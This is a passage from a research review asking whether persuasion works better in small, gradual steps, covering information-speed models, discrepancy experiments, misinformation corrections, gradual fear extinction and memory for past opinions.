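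If information could arrive instantly, the council would reveal everything. From a starting belief of 50%, the receiver would learn half the time that the bypass works, and the council would gain 3 − 1 = 2, for an average of 1. With a tight enough limit on how fast information arrives, the council instead produces evidence until her belief reaches either zero or two thirds. It stops there because another study might lower her belief below two thirds, and winning her support again would take a long time. If studies arrived quickly, such a setback would be brief, and the council would continue until she learned the truth.

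The receiver's belief reaches two thirds with probability 3/4, and the council then gains 1 on average. The council's overall average gain is therefore at most 0.75, and less after subtracting the cost of waiting. The receiver also loses. With full information she would gain 0.5 on average, but at two thirds her expected benefit only just covers her cost, so she gains nothing.

Escudé and Sinander prove that loosening the speed limit never hurts the sender, and that tightening it never increases the information revealed in the long run. The sender could provide the same information over a longer period but prefers not to. A tighter limit can reduce the information revealed even when both sides want the same thing and differ only in their initial beliefs. If the receiver had the council's costs but started at 20% while the council started at 50%, the council would reveal everything if there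 were no speed limit, but under a tight one it would again stop as soon as she supported the bypass.

If receivers themselves refused fast information, they might similarly end up with less evidence, and get it more slowly. This is a conjecture, because the model does not include such receivers.

Going slowly also risks losing the receiver's attention. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2021) models a conversation in which both sides incur a penalty for every moment they spend, and the receiver can stop listening whenever she likes. If she expects too little from the rest of the conversation, she makes up her mind at once and no persuasion takes place. When the penalties are small, she may instead keep listening and learn almost everything, depending on what each side expects the other to do.

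## Whether people resist large or rapid persuasion

A persuader gains little from staying undetected if the receiver rejects the message. If people move a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever position a message argues for, asking for a larger change always produces a larger one. But if large demands make people suspicious of the source or the speed of the change, asking for too much should persuade them less.

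### What happens when a message asks for more

Early studies, including one by Ewing on attitudes to Henry Ford, found that people changed their opinions more when a message was further from their own view. *Communicator-Credibility and Communication-Discrepancy as Determinants of Opinion Change* (Choo, 1960) notes that these studies did not control for two possible distortions: people who start at one end of a scale have more room to move, and extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again. Hovland and Pritzker (1957) dealt with this by setting the amount of change each message advocated independently of the person's starting opinion. They used messages from authoritative sources on topics such as compulsory voting and electricity from atomic power, and opinions still changed more when the message advocated a larger change.

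Hovland, Harvey and Sherif (1957) tested messages about prohibition in two American states that banned alcohol. The messages came from a neutral or anonymous source, and people whose views were far from the message changed their views less than people whose views were closer.

The two 1957 experiments differed in topic and source as well as result. Prohibition mattered a great deal to the participants, and Choo points out that they could easily dismiss an unknown speaker as biased. Choo adds that people who feel strongly about prohibition may differ from moderates in other ways, so those differences, rather than the distance between their views and the message, may explain their resistance.

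*The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change* (Nemecek, 1985) describes attempts to reconcile these findings. In an experiment by Zimbardo (1960), students learned that a close friend disagreed with them, and the largest disagreements changed their opinions most. A close friend is hard to dismiss, which suggests that whether a large disagreement helps or hinders persuasion might depend on who disagrees.

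Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963), in *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, based a prediction on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find conflicting thoughts uncomfortable and try to reduce the conflict. Someone who reads a message she disagrees with can either change her mind or think less of the source. The more credible the source, the harder it is to think less of it.

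Aronson and colleagues independently varied the source's credibility and the distance between its position and the audience's. By Nemecek's account, a highly credible source changed opinions more at a moderate distance than at a small one, and the effect did not fall significantly at a large distance. With a moderately credible source, opinion change rose and then fell as distance increased.

Bochner and Insko (1966) suspected that earlier messages had not been extreme enough to discredit a highly credible source. Their messages recommended from eight hours of sleep a night down to none, and they expected opinion change to rise and then fall as the recommended hours decreased, for both highly and moderately credible sources. A straight line fit the results for the highly credible source well, and the sharp drop in opinion change at zero hours was not statistically significant. Nemecek concludes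 from this line of research that a moderately credible source starts to lose its effect at a smaller distance from the audience's own view than a highly credible source does.

Even a clear drop at zero hours would be hard to interpret. Recommending five hours of sleep only contradicts an opinion about how much people need, but recommending none contradicts the common knowledge that people have to sleep. Readers might reject that message because it is absurd, regardless of how far it is from their own view.

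### Where the turning point lies

A formula by Laroche (1977), which Huang (2020) explains in *The Role of Psychological Discrepancy in Belief Change*, can produce both patterns:

change = D × e^(−γD).

D is the distance between the message and the receiver's opinion, as a fraction of the whole scale. γ sets how quickly a message becomes less persuasive with distance, and depends on the source's credibility and the receiver's involvement. The receiver's opinion changes most when D = 1/γ. If γ is 1 or less, this distance is at least the length of the whole scale, so a more distant message always produces more change.

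| γ | Change at D = 0.25 | Change at D = 0.5 | Change at D = 1 | Most effective distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | End of the scale |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

For a credible source, γ must be low to match the experiments. γ also determines whether small steps are worthwhile. Suppose a persuader wants to move someone halfway across the scale, and each message works as if it were the first. At γ = 4, messages that stay 0.25 ahead of the person's opinion take six rounds, while repeating the most extreme position takes sixteen. At γ = 0.5, the small steps take three rounds, but one extreme message is enough.

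A defender of the formula can easily explain away an experiment that finds no downturn by saying that the turning point lies further out. Only an experiment that includes the furthest position on the scale can rule this out, so Bochner and Insko's range was useful.

### Distance or surprise?

A message far from the receiver's view is often also unexpected. Nemecek takes this point from Kaplowitz and Fink (1983), who argued that someone who knows nothing about a speaker expects him to hold an ordinary opinion, probably much like her own. The apparent effect of distance might therefore be an effect of surprise. This possibility also matters for the speed threshold, which is supposed to depend on what people expect.

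But surprise often makes a message more persuasive. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) had a convicted mobster and a prosecutor argue for giving law enforcement either more or less power. Both were more credible and more persuasive when they argued against their own interests. In a later experiment, people read a mayoral candidate's comments on a company's waste disposal. The same comments persuaded them more when the candidate's background or audience had led them to expect a different view.

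This effect may have a limit. In an experiment with statements about the Watergate scandal, extremely unexpected statements were somewhat less persuasive, and the researchers suggested that readers doubted whether the speaker had said them.

Nemecek tried to separate the effects of distance and surprise in an experiment with 183 students at a small religious college that required them to attend chapel twice a week. Those who read no message wanted an average of 1.87 services a week. The others read a recommendation from one of four people. Students expected an opponent of organised religion to want about 0.3 services a week, a student representative 1.8, a long-serving teacher 2.7 and a leader of the Moral Majority (a conservative Christian movement) 3.9.

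The messages all gave the same balanced arguments and differed only in their source and the number of services recommended. A recommendation of 1.9 services was equally close to the students' own view from either source, but it was far more surprising from the opponent of religion than from the student representative.

Distance explained about 4.1% of the variation in students' answers. Surprise alone explained 1.8%, and almost nothing once Nemecek accounted for distance. Nemecek calls the separate effect of distance significant, but the reported figures imply a p-value of about 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 cutoff.

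The most distant message, in which the Moral Majority leader asked for six services a week, produced the largest change. Students who read it wanted 0.57 more services than those who read no message, about 14% of the distance to the recommendation. Persuasion showed no sign of declining at greater distances, although this message was also one of the most surprising.

This is only weak evidence that surprise doesn't matter, because distance varied over about twice the range that surprise did, the two were strongly correlated, and the balanced arguments persuaded hardly anyone. But the result doesn't support the idea that people reject whatever departs from their expectations. The experiment also didn't vary how quickly students had to accept a position.

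### How much weight people give to distant advice

Another way to study distance is to measure how much weight people give to someone else's estimate. Researchers ask for an answer, show the person some advice and let her revise. The weight of advice is

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If she first dates an event to 1970, sees advice of 1980 and settles on 1974, the weight is 0.4.

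Distant advice can move a person's estimate more than nearby advice does, even when the person gives it less weight. If the weight is 0.4 for advice ten years from the person's estimate and 0.2 for advice thirty years from it, the person moves four years in the first case and six in the second. Distant advice has less effect only if the weight falls by a larger factor than the distance grows.

This is one way to recognise a limit on how far people will move at once. If someone never moved more than five years, her weight at large distances would be five divided by the distance, and her movement would level off instead of falling. If large jumps made her suspicious enough to reject the advice, her movement would fall back towards zero. Movement may have roughly levelled off with the highly credible source in Aronson and colleagues' experiment, but a gradual loss of weight would produce the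 same pattern without any limit.

The evidence conflicts on whether the weight falls at all. In Cohen's drama-club experiment, it stayed the same at every distance.

Huang found evidence that the weight does fall. The study builds on a model by Fink, Kaplowitz and Bauer (1983), in which the weight depends on how far away a message feels:

felt distance = k × D / (U − L).

Here D is the distance in the question's units, U and L are the highest and lowest positions the receiver considers, and k is a constant. The message's weight shrinks exponentially as the felt distance grows.

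Huang illustrates this with someone who would give $20 to a charity, considers anything from $10 to $50, and then hears a request for $100. If she first learns that other people have given between $10 and $500, the request should feel less extreme. If her own view and the message start with equal weight and the constants are 1, this information reduces the felt distance from 80/40 = 2 to 80/490 = 0.16, and she ends at about $57 instead of about $30.

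Huang tested the model on 448 online workers, who read a message recommending a low, moderate or high number of years for a criminal sentence. Huang also varied the highest sentence the workers were likely to consider. He compared four versions of the model, in which felt distance lowers a message's weight, distorts people's impression of what it recommends, does both or does neither. The version in which it only lowers the weight fit the data best. This counts against the contrast effect in social judgment theory, in which people see a distant message as even further away than it is.

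Under the model, persuaders might also succeed by starting with a large demand instead of a small one. Fink and colleagues gave students messages recommending that college tuition rise by 15% or 50%, alone or in pairs. They predicted that the 15% message would feel less extreme after the 50% one, because the larger figure would widen the range students considered, and their results supported this. If large demands simply made people suspicious, opening with one should have made the second message less welcome.

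Average weights can also hide how individuals respond. In *Belief Revision and Delusions*, Kaliuzhna, Chambon and colleagues (2012) asked 30 patients with schizophrenia and 30 healthy people to date 35 historical events, before and after seeing another person's answer. The average weight of advice was 0.39 for the healthy group. But healthy participants kept their original date in 53% of their answers, adopted the advice completely in 28%, and combined the two in only 20%.

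If people usually choose between their own answer and the advice instead of blending the two, the average shift could fall as advice gets more distant because fewer people accept it, even though those who do adopt it fully. Small steps would then help a persuader only by making people more likely to accept the advice.

Confidence also mattered a great deal. Seventeen healthy participants gave at least three confident first answers, and their average weight of advice on those questions was only 0.09. This shows that people may ignore advice simply because they trust what they already know, though Kaliuzhna and colleagues did not test whether distance changed the weight. Only 5.6% of the healthy group's answers moved away from the advice or went past it.

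### What research on misinformation supports

The review by Ecker and colleagues, which Goehle and Griffin cite to support the threshold, contains no evidence on the speed of belief change. In the most relevant experiment it describes, people judged a headline quickly and then had a chance to think again, which reduced their belief in fake news but not in true news. That experiment concerns how long people think about a claim, not how fast their beliefs change. Ecker and colleagues also list "misinformation bombardment" among the subjects researchers do not yet understand well.

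The review does support the claim that familiarity matters. People find a statement more believable if they have seen it before, and this effect can last for months. It can occur even when they know the statement is false. For example, people who have already read that deer meat is called veal find that statement truer than a similar new one, even if they know the right word is venison. Asking people to judge whether a statement is true when they first read it protects them from this effect.

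Ecker and colleagues also report that people believe news headlines more when the headlines fit their worldview. Credible sources generally persuade more, but adding a publisher's logo to a news item did not change how much people believed it. People also often forget where they read something. This could help a gradual persuader, because small steps have their greatest advantage in the source-reliability calculation when the receiver doesn't connect one message with the next.

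Corrections are another test, since they often require people to abandon a belief all at once. In a typical experiment, participants read that arson probably caused a fire and later learn that it didn't. Many still rely on the arson story when they answer questions about the fire, even if they remember the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

Ecker and colleagues describe two ways memory could explain the effect. People may fail to connect the correction with the original claim, or they may connect the two and later recall only the claim. Either could happen to someone who accepted the correction when she read it, so the effect may not be resistance to a sudden change, although it looks like it.

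Detailed corrections work better than bare denials, especially if they give another cause for the event. A bare denial leaves the event unexplained, and people may prefer a false explanation to none. This is some evidence against a speed threshold, because a detailed correction gives the reader more information at once and so should arouse more suspicion if such a threshold exists.

A false claim is also harder to dislodge once people have built an explanation around it. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (Lee and Albarracín, 2025) describes an experiment in which people read case studies suggesting that a taste for risk predicts success as a firefighter. They kept believing this after learning that the researchers had invented the case studies, especially if they had already had to explain the connection. The belief had become part of a larger account of how firefighters succeed, and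 the correction discredited only the case studies.

### Do corrections backfire?

People can also resist a message by moving further from its position. If messages far from a person's view commonly had this effect, corrections of strongly held beliefs should often strengthen those beliefs. Ecker and colleagues review three versions of this "backfire effect" and find little support for any of them.

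Only one study had directly tested the version closest to the information-rate threshold, which holds that too many counterarguments overwhelm people and make a correction fail. The study found that corrections worked better with more counterarguments, provided these were relevant.

According to a second version, repeating a myth to correct it makes the myth more familiar and therefore more believable. An influential but still unpublished study seemed to show this with vaccine leaflets after only half an hour. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, cite several later experiments that did not consistently produce the effect.

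In their first experiment, Swire-Thompson and colleagues compared three ways of correcting myths about climate change for 588 Americans. Some people read the myth before the facts, some read the facts first, and some read only the facts. On a five-point scale of accurate belief, the groups averaged 3.54, 3.64 and 3.50, with no reliable difference. But when asked what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing warming, those who read the myth first answered 77% on average, compared with 89% and 88% in the other groups. The researchers caution that this difference rests on a single question, and they conclude from four experiments that the format of a correction makes little difference.

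Researchers worried most about the worldview backfire effect, in which people cling more tightly to a false belief when a correction threatens their identity. Early experiments suggested that this happens, but later researchers had difficulty reproducing it, partly because some of the original measures were unreliable. Ecker and colleagues note that occasional cases still appear, but report a growing consensus that corrections usually help somewhat, even when they conflict with someone's worldview. Lee and Albarracín also describe backfire effects as uncommon, but warn against repeating misinformation without clearly marking it as false.

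People often discount an unwelcome correction (a reduced weight w), but they seldom move away from it (a negative w). This is consistent with part of social judgment theory's account of resistance, but the boomerang effect it predicts looks like an exception.

### Pressure and pace

People can also object to how a message tries to persuade them. In *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026) showed 5,121 people in five European countries true and false statements about climate change. They altered some of the statements to include one of seven persuasion techniques, such as insulting opponents, appealing to experts or closing the discussion with a phrase like "It's that simple."

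Overall, the techniques reduced agreement, mainly with true statements. Name-calling and phrases that shut down discussion reduced agreement with both true and false statements. Appeals to authority and false either-or choices increased agreement with false statements relative to true ones. The techniques had more effect on people with extreme beliefs about climate change, contrary to what the researchers expected.

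Most Europeans already accept that climate change is real, so agreement with true statements had more room to fall than to rise. Even so, the experiment shows that a persuader can lose support without asking for a larger change in belief. If a fast or extreme message also sounds pushy, researchers could mistake people's dislike of pressure for resistance to large or rapid changes in belief.

In an experiment by Miller and colleagues (1976), described in Chaiken (1980), people found faster speakers more credible and more persuasive. The researchers found no sign that speaking quickly persuaded people by making the message harder to understand or objections harder to think of. But speaking quickly is different from changing someone's mind quickly, since a fast speaker can argue for only a small change in belief.

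Neither the AI conversation trials nor the discrepancy experiments isolated the effect of pace. In the discrepancy experiments, larger changes were also faster.

This research shows that people resist claims inconsistent with beliefs they care about or feel sure of, especially when they can easily dismiss the source. Distance from a person's current view is one form of inconsistency, but its effect varies too much to explain all the resistance. People may accept a large change on atomic power from an expert and refuse a smaller one on a matter of identity. When people were confident, the weight of advice fell to 0.09, even though no one was hurrying them. A fixed limit on the speed of persuasion would not explain these differences, but a limit that rose with trust in the source and fell with confidence in one's own view might.

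Small steps are therefore most likely to help a persuader whom the audience doubts, on an important question where people can hold intermediate positions. A trusted persuader on an unfamiliar question may lose influence by asking for too small a change.

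## Whether small steps produce more lasting change

People who have been persuaded may later return to their old opinions. In the AI conversation trials, most of the change in political attitudes disappeared within five to ten months, while conspiracy beliefs showed no detectable return after two months. If small steps made a change last longer, a patient persuader would have a reason to use them even on a receiver who never rejects anything.

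To test whether small steps produce more lasting change, an experimenter would bring two groups to the same belief, one in a single step and the other in several, and question both again later. The best-known research on starting small, which studies the foot-in-the-door technique, measures compliance instead. In this technique, someone asks for a small favour, such as displaying a small sign, before asking for a large one. The experiments count how many people agree to the large request, but a person may agree out of politeness, or to seem consistent, without changing her mind.

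The closest controlled evidence comes from experiments on fear and memory, many of them with rats. These experiments test a theory about how a large surprise affects an old memory.

### Revising an old memory or starting a new one

A latent state is a hidden condition of the world that a learner infers from what she observes. For example, someone who finds a room warm every morning infers that the heating is on. According to latent-state theory, animals and people group experiences that seem to come from the same state, and keep one memory for each group. The grouping depends on prediction error, the difference between what the learner expected and what she observed. After a small error, she assumes the state is the same and revises her existing memory. After a large one, she infers a new state and starts a new memory, which leaves the old one intact and able to return.

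This gives a threshold unrelated to suspicion. A receiver could accept a startling traffic study completely and still keep her old view of the bypass in a separate memory. Her acceptance would look the same as that of someone who had revised the old view, unless her old view later came back.

The calculation resembles the one for judging a source by the distance of its report. Suppose a learner's old memory predicts a value of 0, give or take a standard deviation of 1, while a new state could produce values with a standard deviation of 10. She starts by giving a new state a 10% probability. If she then observes a value at distance d from her prediction, Bayes' rule gives

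odds of a new state ≈ 0.011 × e^(0.495d²).

The probability of a new state is about 2% at a distance of 1, 7% at 2, 49% at 3 and 97% at 4. A single jump of 4 would almost certainly start a new memory. Four steps of 1 reach the same value with a probability of only 2% at each step, as long as her prediction catches up before the next one. If it moves only half way each time, the gap grows to about 1.9 by the fourth step, which still gives only 6%. (These figures are illustrative and come from no experiment.)

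### Making fear fade gradually

Researchers can teach a rat to fear a tone by following it with a shock to the feet. If they then play the tone many times without a shock, the fear fades, which psychologists call extinction. The fear often returns, either with time or after a reminder shock, so extinction seems not to erase the original memory. According to latent-state theory, the memory survives because the shocks end suddenly and the rat infers that it is in a new situation.

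Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, tried to avoid that signal. They played rats a tone paired with a shock three times, then played the tone 24 more times the next day. An abrupt group received no more shocks. A gradual group received five, after tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became rarer. A reversed group also received five, but after tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so the shocks became more frequent. No group received shocks after the last nine tones.

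The researchers measured fear by how much of each tone a rat spent frozen, moving only to breathe and twitch its whiskers. They tested 47 rats a month later and another 32 after two reminder shocks.

| Group | First experiment: end of extinction | 30 days later | Second experiment: end of extinction | After reminder shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
| Gradual | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
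| Reversed | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

The result was clearer after the reminder shocks, when freezing rose by 41 points in the abrupt group and by 6 in the gradual group. The reversed group had received as many shocks during extinction as the gradual group, yet its freezing rose by 33 points, so the order of the shocks mattered.

The month-long test is weaker evidence. Freezing rose by 4 points in the abrupt group and fell by 8 in the gradual group, but half of this 12-point difference arises because the gradual group froze more at the end of extinction.

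In *Corrigendum*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021) removed a rat that had no data for the month-long test and repeated the analysis. The new analysis showed that the gradual and reversed groups froze more on the day after extinction than at the end of it, while the abrupt group did not. The main finding stood, but the next-day test alone would have made gradual extinction look less effective.

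The shocks in these experiments became less frequent but stayed just as strong, so a rat that expected a shock and got none was still fully surprised. Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, made the steps smaller by weakening the shocks. Their rats first heard four tones that ended in a shock of 0.8 milliamps. For the next three days, the gradual group heard eight tones a day with shocks of 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1 milliamps, while the abrupt group heard the tones alone. Both groups then had further days of tones without shocks, and the researchers tested them two or three weeks later.

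Across six experiments, the 46 rats in the gradual groups and the 47 in the abrupt groups were about equally afraid at the end of extinction. In the later test, the gradual groups froze less, by 0.89 standard deviations (95% interval 0.48 to 1.30). Most groups had only eight rats. In two experiments the advantage appeared only after a reminder shock, and in another only before one.

Two control groups help to explain the benefit. One received the same weaker shocks as the gradual group but in a scrambled order, and its fear returned as strongly as the abrupt group's. Both the scrambled and gradual groups began with a drop from 0.8 to 0.4 milliamps, so a gentle first step was not enough. The other control group went straight from 0.8 to 0.1 milliamps and received weaker shocks overall than the gradual group, but this didn't protect it either.

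Another laboratory had found a benefit from reducing the shock straight to 0.1 milliamps in rats that had first learned to fear a shock of 0.5 milliamps. Kennedy and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that the size of the drop matters. This is consistent with the shock levels, since the drop from 0.5 to 0.1 is no larger in milliamps than the gradual group's first step, but a comparison between laboratories is weak evidence.

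### When gradual change made things worse

In their last two experiments, Kennedy and colleagues either moved extinction to a different box from the one where the rats had learned to fear the tone, or delayed it until three weeks after learning. In both cases the result reversed, and rats given gradual extinction later showed more fear than those given abrupt extinction.

The latent-state model the researchers used did not predict this. In that model, only surprises about the shock can start a new memory, so a new box or a delay should have made no difference. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that surprises about place and time can also start one. If so, a weaker shock in an unfamiliar box may differ enough from the original experience to start a new memory that itself includes shocks.

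The delay result is the bigger problem for gradual persuasion. Most opinions worth changing are much older than three weeks, and people rarely hear opposing arguments in the setting where they formed the opinion. If the rat results applied directly to people, gradual persuasion would often be the worse choice. However, the delay came before the first step, and the steps were always a day apart. None of these experiments varied the time between steps, which would be needed to test for a limit on the rate of information.

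### Human tests of gradual extinction

Results in people have been much less consistent. In *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015) put 31 students in a virtual room, where a blast of air to the neck often accompanied a spider but never a scorpion. During extinction, one group received no more blasts, while the other received them less and less often. The next day, everyone received two blasts as a reminder.

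When the researchers then played a sudden loud noise, the abrupt group startled more if the spider was present than if the scorpion was. The gradual group showed no such difference. But the two groups did not differ in how much they sweated or in how likely they thought something unpleasant was to happen, though neither measure had shown clear extinction in the first place. Wang, Luck and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of gradual extinction training*, add that the groups' startle responses already differed at the end of extinction, so the difference on the second day may not reflect how much fear returned.

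Wang and colleagues tried the 2013 schedule in a study of 108 people, using a picture of a fish, a picture of a bird, and a shock that each person had rated as unpleasant but not painful. They could not test whether fear returned less after gradual extinction, because the gradual group's fear had not gone away. On the last extinction trial, this group still expected a shock more after the picture that had been paired with shock than after the safe picture.

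After the pictures changed back to their original background, the expectation of a shock, on a scale from 10 to 90, rose by 27 points in the abrupt group and 9 in the gradual group. The smaller rise does not by itself show protection against relapse, because the gradual group had kept more of its expectation and so had less to regain.

The reason seems to be that people worked out the shock schedule, which rats may not have done, though Wang and colleagues admit that this explanation is speculative. In the gradual group, the gaps between shocks had grown from two trials to three, four and five, so the next shock would have been due on trial 21. Trial-by-trial ratings show that this group's expectation of a shock climbed until then and fell when no shock came. In the reversed group, where the gaps were shrinking, expectation was high on trial 16, when that pattern would have produced another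 shock.

A receiver's ability to predict where a series of messages is heading could undermine gradual persuasion. If she sees that each article about the bypass goes a little further than the last, she can react to the position she expects the series to reach instead of the next step. She might then resist that position early. She might also come to expect the change, and on Goehle and Griffin's account expected change causes no surprise.

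Other human experiments have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues describe three experiments by Quintero and colleagues, with 339 people in total, that found no difference between abrupt and gradual extinction in how readily the expectation of an unpleasant event came back. In another experiment, people learned to associate a cue with chocolate mousse. Gradual extinction made them slower to relearn to expect the mousse, but did not affect how much they wanted it.

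### Remembering where a change began

Latent-state theory also makes a prediction that researchers can test without shocks. If gradual change revises a single memory, the learner should forget how things were at the start. An abrupt change should preserve the early memory, because later experience goes into a separate one.

In *Statistical Computations Underlying the Dynamics of Memory Updating* (2014), Gershman, Radulescu and colleagues showed people sequences of lines that varied in length and angle. In some sequences, the line changed a little each time. In others, it also changed in small steps, but with one large jump in the middle. The total distance from the first line to the last was about the same in both, so the experiment comes close to comparing one large change with the same change split into small steps. After each sequence, people redrew one of the first three lines from memory.

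After a gradual sequence, people's drawings were further from the first line and closer to the last than after a sequence with a jump. People seemed to blend the early lines with the later ones unless a jump separated them.

The researchers also compared four mathematical models. The one that best matched the drawings allowed for several memories that could each change over time, but it was only marginally better than a version in which each memory stayed fixed. When people guessed the next line, a model with a single changing memory did about as well, so the evidence for separate memories comes only from the recall task.

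In the winning model, a memory also tolerates surprises better the longer it goes unused, because the world has had time to change. That should make an old memory easier to revise, but the three-week delay in the rat experiments removed the benefit of small steps. Researchers will need to explain this conflict before they can use the theory to advise on timing.

The paper describes similar findings in other areas. When people saw one face slowly turn into another, they were more likely to think the two faces belonged to the same person than when they saw the stages in a mixed order. In another experiment, researchers rotated what people saw as they reached for a target. If the rotation built up gradually, the distortion in people's movements afterwards lasted longer, or was at least stronger, than if the rotation began all at once. In a further study, people could recover a movement skill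 more than a year after learning it gradually.

These results concern perception and movement, and the people drawing lines answered within the same session. They are still closer to human belief than freezing is. If opinions behave like the lines, someone who has changed her mind slowly would misremember her original opinion as closer to her current one.

### From fear to opinions

The rat experiments are better designed than any of the persuasion trials because they separate how well a treatment works at first from how well its effect lasts. A persuasion experiment could do the same by bringing two groups to equal confidence in the bypass, one with a single strong study and the other with nine weak ones. Both groups would then be questioned again a month later, in a different setting, or after seeing one argument for their old view. On latent-state theory, the group that changed abruptly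 should return further towards its old opinion in all three tests.

The existing persuasion trials can't replace this experiment because no group in them changed its mind slowly, so nobody knows whether a slower change would have lasted better. The lasting fall in conspiracy beliefs after one conversation with an AI is still hard to reconcile with a simple rule that large surprises leave old beliefs untouched. A defender of the theory could reply that the AI addressed each person's own reasons for the belief, which may have led them to revise it instead of forming a separate memory.

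A rat in these experiments also faces a much simpler problem than a receiver. It experiences the shock directly, so it has no speaker to distrust. It can't think of counterarguments, and it has no peers to remind it of its former opinion. Gradual extinction may therefore help explain how a memory changes after evidence is accepted, but not whether a person would accept the evidence.

Step size is equally hard to translate to persuasion. Kennedy and colleagues could halve a current, but halving the evidence for a bypass doesn't necessarily halve the reader's surprise. One modest fact may upset a whole set of beliefs, and a long report may contain nothing its reader didn't expect.

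### Adding up weak evidence

A separate line of research asks whether small pieces of evidence move people further in the first place. The tendency that Augenblick and colleagues found in their card experiments, to overinfer from weak evidence and underinfer from strong, suggests that they might. The curve that fits people's answers is

perceived evidence = 0.88 × (true evidence)^0.76,

with evidence measured in nats of log-odds. On this curve, a single card worth 95% leaves people at about 88%. If the same evidence came as nine equal cards, and people applied the formula to each and added the results, they would reach about 97%.

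The 97% is an extrapolation, since Augenblick and colleagues never showed anyone nine cards in a row. The arithmetic behind it implies that dividing evidence into n equal pieces multiplies its perceived strength by n^0.24, which is 1.7 for nine pieces and 3 for a hundred. A persuader could then create as much certainty as she liked by cutting one fact into ever smaller pieces. That seems doubtful, since at some point people must stop treating each piece as separate evidence, or stop paying attention.

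The same research also tested division more directly, with the opposite result. Under the formula, three matching cards should produce a response 30% larger, in log-odds, than one card with the same total strength. Instead, people gave three cards shown together less weight. In the published paper, this reduction was about the same at every strength. In the working paper, Augenblick and colleagues found it whether the cards all agreed or partly conflicted. Cards that arrive one at a time might have a different effect.

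Another difficulty is that someone who receives a sequence of messages is at 50% only before the first. In a follow-up with 500 more people, Augenblick and colleagues set the starting probability at a quarter, a third or a half. People still overreacted to weak cards and underreacted to strong ones. They also gave the starting probability about 98% of the weight that Bayes' rule requires, measured in log-odds.

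That small neglect would build up over a series. If someone kept 98% of her earlier log-odds with each new piece of evidence, she would be about 96% confident after nine weak cards, instead of 97%. If she kept only 86%, she would be 88% confident, and the persuader would gain nothing by dividing the evidence. The follow-up found no such neglect with weak cards in particular, which favours small steps. But the experimenters had told people the starting probabilities, and a belief that someone has built up from earlier messages may be easier to neglect.

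People who find the evidence hard to judge are most open to this effect. It was stronger among people who did worse on a short reasoning test, and it weakened with practice. When the two decks had less symmetrical mixtures of suits, which made the calculation harder, the exponent in the formula fell from 0.76 to 0.56. With a lower exponent, dividing the same evidence into smaller pieces adds more to its total effect on belief. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, similarly propose a model in which limited attention and imprecise thinking produce overreaction when the environment is complex.

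Overinference also requires people to know which way the evidence points. A spade favours the deck with more spades, but if someone can't tell whether a traffic count supports or undermines the bypass, Augenblick and colleagues expect her to lean towards not reacting. Much political evidence is ambiguous in this way, especially when it is weak. A persuader who makes each message small enough to seem harmless may also make it hard to tell which side the message supports.

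### Weak evidence and unstable beliefs

To test people on something other than cards, Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning at different moments in an imaginary game. A basket early in the game is weak evidence of who will win, while one near the end may decide the game. Fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted to baskets in the fourth, with the switch coming in the third.

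This is closer to forming an ordinary opinion than making judgments about a deck of cards is, because the fans had no exact probabilities and could use what they knew about the sport. It also resembles receiving a series of messages, since they updated their estimates as events unfolded. But they had no stake in the imaginary teams, and no one was trying to persuade them.

The researchers found the same pattern in about 260,000 sporting events on a betting market and in twenty years of option prices on the American stock market. Prices moved more than the news justified when the final result was still far off and daily news was little help in predicting it. In the last two weeks before an option expired, prices moved by the right amount or too little.

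The early movements in the options market went back and forth. Traders who overreacted to a weak piece of good news also overreacted to the next piece of bad news, so their large response to small signals did not produce lasting change. In the nine-card calculation, every card favours the same side. A persuader could reproduce that only by controlling everything the receiver hears about the bypass. If the receiver also hears weak evidence against the bypass, from a neighbour or a local paper, she will overreact to that too, which will help to undo the persuader's small steps.

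## Whether people notice that their own beliefs have moved

A receiver who has accepted every message could still detect the persuasion by noticing that her view has changed, which requires comparing it with her earlier one. The formal tests for slow change assume a record of past beliefs, but most people keep none and have to rely on memory. If she misremembers her earlier view, the persuader may not need small steps to escape detection.

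Most research on this question covers belief changes within a single session. It shows how well people remember their old views, but not whether slow change is harder to notice.

### Remembering an earlier opinion

Bem and McConnell (1970) changed people's attitudes by having them write essays against their own views. People who believe they chose freely to write such an essay tend to shift towards what they wrote. Bem and McConnell then asked participants to recall the attitudes they had stated a week earlier. A control group remembered accurately, but the essay writers, whose attitudes had changed substantially, reported that they had held their current view all along.

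Critics replied that the order of the questions might have produced this result. Someone who has just stated her current view may feel she ought to report a past view that matches it.

Goethals and Reckman (1973) asked high-school students about 30 social issues, including whether to bus children between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they put students into groups of three who agreed with each other about busing. A fourth student, who was secretly working for the researchers, joined each group and argued persistently for the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing came to oppose it, and those who had opposed it became much more moderate.

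The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers and warned them that they would check. On average, the former supporters recalled having been opponents, and more strongly opposed than the original opponents recalled being. A control group remembered its answers well. No student said the discussion had changed their position, and many said it had broadened their understanding or supported what they already thought. The change followed a single conversation, so it was not gradual.

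Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, measured the size of the error. At the start of term, psychology students rated how far they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Wolfe and Williams invited back those with firm views on either side, 245 in all across two experiments. Six to eleven weeks later, each student read a text of about 1,900 words arguing for one side, then stated their current belief and tried to recall their original rating.

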